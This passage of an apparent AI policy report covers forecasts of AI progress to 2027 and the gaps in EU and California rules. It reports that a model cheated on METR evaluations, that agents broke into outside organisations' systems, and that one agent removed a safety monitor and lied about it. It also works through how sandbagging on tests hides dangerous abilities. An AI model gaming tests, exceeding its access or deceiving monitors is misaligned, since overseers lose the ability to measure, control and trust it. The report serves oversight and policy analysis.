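Laplace's rule also assumes that each year is an independent trial, which the years since 2012 were not. Many of them benefited from the same growth in compute and investment, and one failure could end several sources of progress together. Another way to apply the rule is to count waves instead of years. There have been three: image recognition, large pre-trained language models, and reasoning training. Each new wave arrived before the last had run out, and three successes with no failures give a 1/5 chance that the next wave fails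 to arrive in time. The waves have lasted just under five years each, so this works out at a little over 4% a year. This agrees with the other estimates partly by luck, since someone else might count two waves or five.

The possible causes of a plateau have also changed. In 1973 a few government agencies paid for most AI research, so a few decisions could stop much of it. In 2026 companies fund the work with money from investors and customers, which protects it from a single hostile report but exposes it to a market crash. AI systems also do a quarter of a leading company's model research, which makes a plateau less likely, and some company leaders ask governments to slow them down, which makes one more likely. Most of the years in the record had no equivalent of either change, so counting past years can't show which matters more.

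Computing a base rate from the predictions themselves would be a worse mistake. If seven plateau predictions have failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/9 chance of success, but those seven aren't a random sample. They are famous partly because they failed, and a list of famous boom predictions would look just as bad for the optimists. Marcus made two of the seven, and several concern the same trend in overlapping years, so they amount to far fewer than seven independent tests. Muehlhauser found the same sampling problem in an existing collection of AI forecasts, about 70% of which came from early AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, or one man's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

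### What forecasters expected in 2026

Most published forecasts are about a milestone rather than a plateau, and they define the milestone differently. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasting site Metaculus has one question about a "weakly general" system, which must pass a fixed set of tests, including a video game. It has another about a general system, which must also assemble a model car.

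The AI Futures Project forecasts a superhuman AI researcher. It defines this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a probability for AI that could automate all white-collar work. Zvi Mowshowitz responded in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

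| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if the milestone comes before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | August 2028 for a weakly general system, October 2032 for a general one |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of automating all white-collar work before 2028 |
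| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | February 2026 | A slowdown or plateau, steady progress and rapid acceleration all plausible by 2030 |

The forecasts for 2047 and 2050 do not imply a plateau in 2027, because AI could improve at its recent pace for years and still fall short of excellent professionals in some occupation, particularly if judgment and reliability improve slowly. The Metaculus dates are four years apart largely because one question requires a robot. Only the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explicitly includes a plateau, and it gives no probabilities.

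The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts most. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the group cut its estimate of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. At that point, Kokotajlo gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, he and his colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much.

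The most important new evidence for Lifland and colleagues was METR's report on Anthropic. If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as it used to, and would improve them 1.2 times as fast without AI, then AI multiplies its pace by about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the scenario was too fast on most of its published measures.

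Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's own model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. When a measurement is that surprising, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose that METR's method would always find a speed-up of that size if one existed, and would mistakenly find one in a fifth of the cases where it didn't. Starting from 4%, the chance that the speed-up is real would rise only to 17%. If the method made that mistake in a twentieth of those cases, the chance would rise to 45%. The AI Futures Project instead kept only the runs of its model that matched METR's estimate. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027.

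The group's conclusion does not depend wholly on METR's guess about what caused the acceleration. Extending Anthropic's published data on how much research Claude automates gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Neither estimate uses METR's guess, though the data come from one company and from workers who may exaggerate. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

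Alarm about 2027 has spread well beyond this group. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a reasonable chance of a deadly disaster or an overthrown government within six months. The article calls his view an outlier and says most people in the AI safety community still expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. A sceptic and METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate needs more concrete evidence, which Anthropic's redactions had removed.

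### Projecting the time horizon to December 2027

METR's trend can be extended without any assumption about superhuman researchers. The starting point is GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026, which leaves 15 months until December 2027. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of:

2^(15/d)

The table uses three growth rates: METR's latest doubling time, the seven-month doubling time it found for the full series since 2019, and no growth. The last column allows for measurement error by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

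| Doubling time | Growth in 15 months | Horizon in December 2027 | Range with measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 18-fold | 720 hours, or 18 working weeks | 310 to 1,650 hours |
| 7 months | 4.4-fold | 177 hours, or about four and a half working weeks | 77 to 410 hours |
| No growth | None | 40 hours, or one working week | 17 to 92 hours |

The 2.3-fold error comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. METR treats its estimates of those times as exact. The reanalysis found that a consistent error as large as the differences between people would change every horizon by that factor. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

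If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, its estimate of the doubling time would be too long. Those people would have worked faster than its usual testers, making the long tasks look shorter than they should and newer models' horizons too low. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

Cheating also makes horizon estimates uncertain. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs.

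A single measurement in December 2027 might not distinguish slow growth from no growth. The projections for seven-month doubling and for no growth differ by a factor of only 4.4, much less than the width of METR's interval for Opus 4.6. METR would need results from several models, and tasks much longer than a working week, to tell the two apart.

### A probability for 2027

Base rates of about 4% to 6% a year are a sensible starting point for the chance that a general plateau begins by the end of 2027. As of late 2026, companies already hold better models than they have released, such as OpenAI's November model, whose pre-training loss is lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's. Releasing them would raise public scores in 2027 even if all research stopped. But laws or an agreement among companies could now deliberately halt progress, a possibility that no earlier year's record reflects. These two factors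 roughly cancel, which leaves a chance of about 5%. That figure is a judgment, and anywhere from 2% to 10% would be defensible.

The chance that anyone could confirm a plateau by the deadline is smaller, because growth would have to stop around the turn of the year. If the chance of a stall starting is 5% a year, the chance of one starting in any given three months is just over 1%.

A slowdown is much more likely than a plateau, perhaps one chance in four, because it requires only one important input to grow more slowly. *METR time horizons now 10x year* and Ord both forecast slowdowns, which could still arrive in 2027 without producing a plateau. Even if time horizons went back to doubling every seven months, the best models would end 2027 with a horizon of more than four working weeks.

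## What rules written for 2025 systems would miss by 2027

If a plateau is as unlikely as the record suggests, the rules of 2025 will apply in 2027 to systems far more capable than any their drafters had seen. The EU's rules will handle this better than California's law because they call for developers to repeat many checks as a model changes, while California's law relies more on a report at release. Neither deals well with models that a company uses but does not sell, or with copies it can no longer recall.

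### The duties and the assumptions behind them

Since 2 August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose AI model in the EU has had to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely. Their providers must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce those risks. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model from intruders.

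The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these duties into detailed commitments. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups behind its Safety and Security chapter. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, covers developers whose models exceed a training-compute threshold (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). All covered developers must report critical safety incidents. Those earning more than $500 million a year must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report to the state on risks from internal use. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for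 the disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Many companies had already written their own safety frameworks. METR compared twelve and found that they all included capability thresholds, security for model parameters, and deployment safeguards. SB 53 makes such promises partly enforceable, but each company still chooses its own thresholds.

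| Duty | Where it applies | What it seems to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Assess a model fully before release | Code, SB 53, company frameworks | The most capable models are on the market or soon will be |
| Review the safety framework every year | Code (sooner if circumstances change), SB 53 | A year of progress will not overtake the framework |
| Protect the model's parameters from theft | AI Act, Code, SB 53 | Attackers are mostly human teams with limited budgets |
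| Test for dangerous abilities | AI Act, Code, company frameworks | Tests can tell a dangerous model from a safe one |
| Report serious incidents | AI Act, Code, SB 53 | A serious incident causes obvious harm |
| Restrict or withdraw a model that proves too risky | Code | The developer still controls access to it |

The last column lists assumptions inferred from how the duties work. Drafters rarely state such assumptions, and the Code contains safeguards against several of them.

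### Cyber capability

Cyber capability is the clearest example of how quickly a safety framework can go out of date. Before April 2025, no model could complete the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) expert-level hacking exercises, which require finding and exploiting a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

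AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must chain many steps together. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by mid-May a newer version of Mythos Preview had also finished AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts.

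The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a level similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in these tests, and that AISI increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of better programming and autonomy. A developer could therefore pass a cyber threshold without trying to build a hacking tool.

The ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise models for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation. GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into AISI's harder Zero Energy network every time it tried.

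AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also describes a change of pace in the length of cyber task that models can complete. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, equivalent to 2.8-fold growth a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that the estimate is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time with a limited number of tokens. The next two models AISI reported on did substantially better than either trend predicted, but AISI does not know whether they mark a faster trend.

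OpenAI's classifications moved just as fast. Its Preparedness Framework rates a model's dangerous capabilities as "High" if they could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if they could open new ones. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyber, which it did as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, February 2026). Less than seven months later, in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model.

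A yearly review is too slow for such a change. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, so a developer could pass from one level to the next between reviews without breaking that rule. The Code is stricter because signatories must reassess their framework early if a model's capabilities have changed materially, and must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached.

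The Code also requires developers to define a risk tier that the model has not reached. A framework with only two tiers cannot meet that requirement for a model already in the upper one. A developer in OpenAI's position has to add a tier above Critical or find another way to comply, and the Code gives no guidance on what such a tier should contain.

The Code makes a more specific assumption about attackers' resources. It tells signatories to protect their models against threats that include outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on Zero Energy, a simulated network, cost a median of $168 each, so €1 million would pay for about 6,000 of them. An AI company's network should be much harder to enter, and OpenAI restricts access to Astra's full cyber abilities. Even so, an attacker's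 budget is a far weaker guide to what the attacker can do than it was in 2025. The Code also requires signatories to consider expected model capabilities when they set their security goal, which gives regulators a basis for demanding more.

### Agents that work for days

The longest 50% time horizon grew from about three hours in August 2025 to about a working week in September 2026. An agent working on a task that long makes many decisions that nobody reviews individually.

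Under SB 53, a developer must publish the law's main public report when it makes a new model, or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, available to others. The developer's own framework describes which modifications are substantial. The law does not mention scaffolds or inference budgets, so a company that gives an old model better memory and a hundred times as many tokens can argue that it has not modified the model.

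Such changes can matter a great deal. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its cyber ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. AISI expects it would have improved further with more tokens.

A product can change quickly while keeping its name. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview finished one cyberattack range, "The Last Ones," in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the earlier version, and that Anthropic also gave it to its partners. With only ten attempts each, luck could explain that difference. Luck is less likely to explain why the newer version also finished a second range, which no model had finished before.

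*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that compute governance treats the trained model as the thing to regulate, and that the main compute thresholds do not cover inference. This is true of the thresholds but too broad a claim about the duties that follow from them. The Code lists inference compute as a possible trigger for new, lighter evaluations. It also lists further post-training, access to more tools and increased inference compute as reasons to update a model's risk report. For a company's most capable models on the market, an update is due at least every six months unless nothing relevant has changed, a stronger model is less than a month away, or the model counts as no riskier than one already assessed.

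In Europe, then, the rules are limited more by what developers can know than by the single check at release. Signatories have to test a model with the tools and scaffolds they plan to use, or know others use with similar models. Their testing must also match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. Neither duty covers a scaffold that somebody invents three months later, which the developer can learn about only by monitoring after release.

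Evaluators could also run short of time. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. At METR's latest growth rate, time horizons would reach about 18 working weeks by December 2027. An agent working five times as fast as a person would need six days of continuous running for one attempt at a task of that length. Evaluators could run many attempts at once, but they would have time for only four rounds of running the test, studying the results and revising it. Reading the records of such long runs would also take time. This is a projection, and a slowdown would postpone the problem.

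### Models that companies use but do not release

The rules of 2025 mostly treat release as the point when a model starts to matter to the public. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models that were more capable than their products, and Anthropic's staff were already using theirs for their own work.

California's legislators anticipated the risks of internal deployment in SB 53. The law requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

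But the duty covering internal use is weaker than the one for released models. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use alone never requires a public report. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law, and no outside evaluator has to check them.

A 2026 METR review shows why an outside check matters. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed had it relied on that evidence alone. In summarizing a staff survey, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR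 expected Anthropic to revise the public version, but California would learn of such errors only if somebody looked for them.

European law is less clear on internal use. The EU AI Act requires providers to assess risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. Yet its definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. A company could claim that this exception covers an unreleased model that writes the company's training code, though a regulator could answer that 30,000 agents doing daily engineering work are no longer a prototype.

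Ansari cites a legal analysis that finds the Act covers internally deployed systems, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how to apply it at the level of inference. The Code supports the broader reading, because signatories promise to manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release. But their detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market. It must describe how they have used the model to develop or evaluate other models, which gives regulators useful information, but only after the internal use has happened.

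The delay would matter more in 2027 if AI takes over more of the research. A company could use one unreleased model to build the next and sell neither for many months. Regulators would then have no full report on either model while the company gained most of the benefit and the public bore any risk without knowing it.

### Tests that no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones

Almost every duty on the list depends on evaluations. An evaluation fails as a safeguard once all the strongest models pass it, or once a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behavior in response.

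In November 2025, AISI still had cyber ranges that no model could finish. By May 2026, one model had finished both of AISI's main ranges. AISI had warned a month earlier that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and it planned to add monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. A company framework that refers to a test by name will lose its meaning when models saturate that test.

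Saturation could also affect an exemption in the Code, which lets signatories skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. On the easy test described earlier, with a difficulty of 130 on the ECI scale, a model at 160 would score 99.8% and one at 170 close to 100%, although ten points is most of a year's progress. The exemption is safe as long as somebody keeps replacing benchmarks that can no longer detect such gains. The Code limits the danger by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a margin for uncertainty, and by denying the exemption when there are other grounds to expect more risk.

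A model that recognises a test can produce a much larger error. Imagine a model that completes 60% of dangerous tasks when it believes the situation is real, but holds back and completes only 10% when it notices a test. If it notices 80% of the tests, its measured score is:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%

A company whose threshold was 50% would conclude that the model was safely below it. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging. The figures are invented, but Anthropic's audits found that models sometimes recognise tests, and METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on them. Neither finding shows that a released model has hidden a dangerous ability from its evaluators.

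The Code tells signatories to reduce the chance of sandbagging, for example by fine-tuning the model to do its best or by changing its tools and computing budget. It also tells them to give evaluators access, where appropriate, to the model's written reasoning and to a version with fewer safeguards. SB 53 has no comparable standard. It forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk but protects statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer deceived by its own model would probably not be liable.

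### Agents that reached outside systems

In 2026 several agents under test affected other organisations' computers. OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face in July, and METR investigated and reported on the incident in August. Anadolu Agency reported the same month that Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. One of the models was for internal use. In September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India.

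The two sets of rules treat such events very differently.

| Event | Deadline under the Code | Deadline under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if it meets the definition of a critical safety incident |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 15 days, if it meets that definition |
| Death | 10 days | 15 days, if it meets that definition |
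| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days, if it meets that definition |
| Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours |

The Code's deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident (August 2026) says the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. The Code's rule for a serious cybersecurity breach would have required an initial report by 25 July.

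SB 53 might not have required a report at all. A "critical safety incident" in SB 53 has to fit one of four descriptions:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

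A break-in that hurts nobody and costs far less than $1 billion does not obviously fit any of the first three. The fourth requires deception, which is not needed to break into another company's network, and it excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit that deception. A developer could reasonably conclude that it need not report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, though a cautious one would report it anyway.

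The fourth description could fit some events that cause no visible harm, such as when the GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor and lied about it. That looks like deception aimed at monitoring, and a report would be due within 15 days if it also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer, which has an interest in the answer, makes that judgment first.

The Code has a wider reach, but it binds only its signatories, and other companies have only the Act's general duty to report serious incidents. It is also uncertain how the Code applies to unreleased models, which matters because developers often test a model before they sell it. The Code asks signatories to learn from near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, yet it sets no deadline for reporting a near miss on its own. Its deadlines for serious incidents start only when an incident is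 discovered, so they don't lead to earlier discovery.

The incidents of 2026 are small compared with the harms legislators had in mind when they wrote the law. They matter because a regulator that hears only about disasters cannot see a pattern of smaller failures beforehand. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which helped prepare the way for SB 53, recommended adverse event reporting for a similar reason. Such reports would help regulators learn what harms AI causes in use and whether existing authorities could deal with them.

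### Open-weight models that catch up

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on rented chips and fine-tune it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that such models trailed the best models by about three months on average, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. They remained close behind in 2026. According to SiliconANGLE, Xiaomi claimed in September that its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on Artificial Analysis's index of model intelligence, while Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58. These scores don't show how many months open-weight models now lag, and benchmark scores may overstate the abilities of models that learned from a stronger model's answers.

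If open-weight models lag by three months to a year, one as capable as GPT-6 Astra was at its release in September 2026 would appear between December 2026 and September 2027. OpenAI put Astra's full cyber abilities behind access controls, which a company cannot do with a model whose parameters it publishes.

Several duties become harder to carry out or enforce at that point. The Code requires signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary when its risks turn out to be unacceptable. A developer can remove an open-weight model from its own website, but not from the computers of people who have downloaded it. Bans on certain uses are also hard to enforce when the developer cannot see what people do with the model. Ansari notes that fine-tuning removes safeguards built into a model, although a company that hosts the model can keep its own controls around it.

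Barnett judges the release of a catastrophically dangerous model to be almost impossible to reverse. The parameters of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an inexpensive disk, and a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. Barnett's judgment covers only models that dangerous, but the same reasoning about storage and chips applies to any downloadable model.

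The Code also exempts a model from its security commitments when at least one open-weight model is more capable. This is sensible because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. But it makes every company's security duties depend on the most capable open-weight model that any developer chooses to release. If open-weight models in 2027 matched the leading models of late 2026, companies could stop protecting all of their models below that level under the Code.

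California's legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need additional legislation. The law's duties for large developers do not apply to a small company that publishes a model as capable as last year's best. Legislators left this gap deliberately to avoid burdening small firms, but it becomes riskier as the models those firms can build become more capable.

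### Where the rules may ask too much

A rule can also fail by guarding against a danger that does not exist yet. Many safety frameworks treat help with biological weapons as a leading risk, so biology is the best test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted practical tasks. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

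The trial does not support the idea that 2025 models turned beginners into capable laboratory workers. A rule that made companies refuse a wide range of biology questions on that assumption would have frustrated students and researchers while preventing little harm. The Code encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly limiting useful biomedical work.

However, the percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the AI group, so the result is compatible with AI help having doubled the success rate. The trial also provides little evidence about experts, who may ask better questions, or about the much stronger models of late 2026. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared, so nobody knows whether a rule that was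 too strict in 2025 would still be too strict in 2027.

Some people make a serious case that legislators should regulate only harm that has already occurred. Legislators can learn from observed harm which products cause damage, who suffers and which precautions would have helped, whereas a forecast may lead to years of paperwork about something that never happens, which burdens small companies most. Vague triggers add to the burden. Ansari cites a critic who says that the AI Act creates legal uncertainty by relying on "systemic risk" and leaves private companies to define the risks.

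Bommasani and colleagues reply that simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies are good evidence too, alongside past harm. Their argument is strongest where the damage would be large and hard to undo, because a legislature that waits for the first case will have waited too long. It is weaker for small, reversible harms, where a government can wait for the first cases and still act before much damage is done. The agent incidents of 2026 fall between the two. They were breaches of real organisations, so even someone who accepts only observed harm as evidence now has grounds to require reports of such incidents.

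The rules already include some limits on what they require. SB 53 excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere in a similar form, which would rule out much of what a chatbot tells a beginner. Under the Code, a signatory need not send its six-monthly update if the model has not changed, and small companies may write shorter reports. If capabilities did level off in 2027, complying with these duties would cost less even if the law did not change. Companies would still have fixed costs, such as keeping certain records for at least ten years.

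### The gaps by date and confidence

Confidence here means confidence that the duty would fail or go too far in the way described, not that anyone would suffer serious harm as a result.

| Gap | Main evidence | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly framework reviews are too slow for cyber capability | OpenAI went from High to Critical in under seven months, and a model finished both of AISI's main ranges | February to September 2026 | High |
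| Security goals assume that attackers have to pay human experts | Median cost of $168 per attack on a simulated network | Late 2026 | Medium, because real networks have better defences |
| SB 53 requires no new report when only the scaffold or token budget changes | The text of the law, and gains from larger token budgets in AISI's tests | September 2025 and April 2026 | High for SB 53, low for the Code |
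| Evaluation periods are too short for agents that work for months | METR's trend continued to 18 working weeks | **Projected for December 2027** | Low |
| Companies use stronger models internally without a full outside check | Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and METR's review of Anthropic's evidence | 2026 | High in California, medium in the EU |
| Saturated tests no longer separate the best models | Both of AISI's main ranges completed | May 2026 | High |
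| Models hide dangerous abilities during tests | Signs that models recognise tests, but no confirmed case in a released model | 2026, **with more cases possible in 2027** | Low to medium |
| Breaches without injury or huge losses escape SB 53's reporting duty | Incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic agents, set against the legal definition | April to September 2026 | Medium, because no court has interpreted it |
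| Open-weight models match the restricted models of autumn 2026 | A lag of three months in 2025, and a remaining gap in scores in September 2026 | **Projected for December 2026 to September 2027** | Medium |
| Biology rules restrict more than the risk justifies | Randomised trial of novices with mid-2025 models | Published February 2026 | Medium for 2025 models, low for **2027 models** |

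## How training-compute thresholds work and how they go out of date

Most of the duties described so far apply only to models above a compute threshold, an amount of training computation that lawmakers use as a rough sign of dangerous ability. The threshold stays fixed, while developers learn to get more capability from each operation and can afford more operations every year. As a result, some potentially dangerous models fall below the threshold, and a growing number of unremarkable ones exceed it.

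### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Lawmakers who want extra duties for the most dangerous models need a way to identify those models early, ideally before release. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a detailed case for counting training operations. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. None of these links is fully reliable, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They still prefer it as a starting point because the better proxies are much harder to measure.

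A developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it starts. At six operations per parameter for each token, training a Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens takes roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Austria's regulator puts the figure at 3.8 × 10²⁵, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Because developers know this number before there is a model whose capabilities can be tested, a law can require them to guard the model against theft while it is still in training.

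Training cost also rises with compute. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, which they call optimistic, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million. A threshold at either level leaves out universities and most small companies. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a similar shortcut for websites, placing extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

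Outsiders can in principle check the training compute a developer reports. A cloud company can estimate it from how many chips the developer used and for how long, without seeing the developer's data or code. But regulators rely on the developer's own figure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical check on reported compute in the EU, the US or the UK. Software has recognised AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it on developers who try to hide their training.

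### The thresholds in law

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have such capabilities under Article 51(2) once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model nonetheless poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

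The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) cites this power in discussing a biology model that took only 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The paper says models above 10²⁵ FLOP are classified automatically, but a provider can rebut the presumption.

Legislators amended the AI Act during 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The 10²⁵ presumption was still in force in September, when Ansari published a survey of compute rules.

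In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Three weeks before that, no known model had crossed the higher threshold, according to Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, but two had crossed it by April.

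State legislation kept using the order's threshold after the order ended. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 use the same figure. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, combined it with a training cost above $100 million. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024, he asked whether a law should be based on the number of computations at all or on a system's actual risks.

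| Rule | Threshold | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | 10²³ FLOP, for models with general uses | The model normally counts as general-purpose, which brings documentation and copyright duties |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can try to rebut |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | The model counts as a frontier model |
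| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological sequence models | The developer had to report to the federal government |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations and a cost above $100 million | The model would have become a "covered model" |

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that no policy explains the choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over other numbers. Heim and Koessler offer a partial explanation. In 2024, a threshold of 10²⁵ covered models at the frontier, while 10²⁶ covered only models beyond it, so the choice depended on whether lawmakers worried about existing models or only about the next generation.

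### What goes into the count

The AI Act's Recital 111 counts computation that enhances a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

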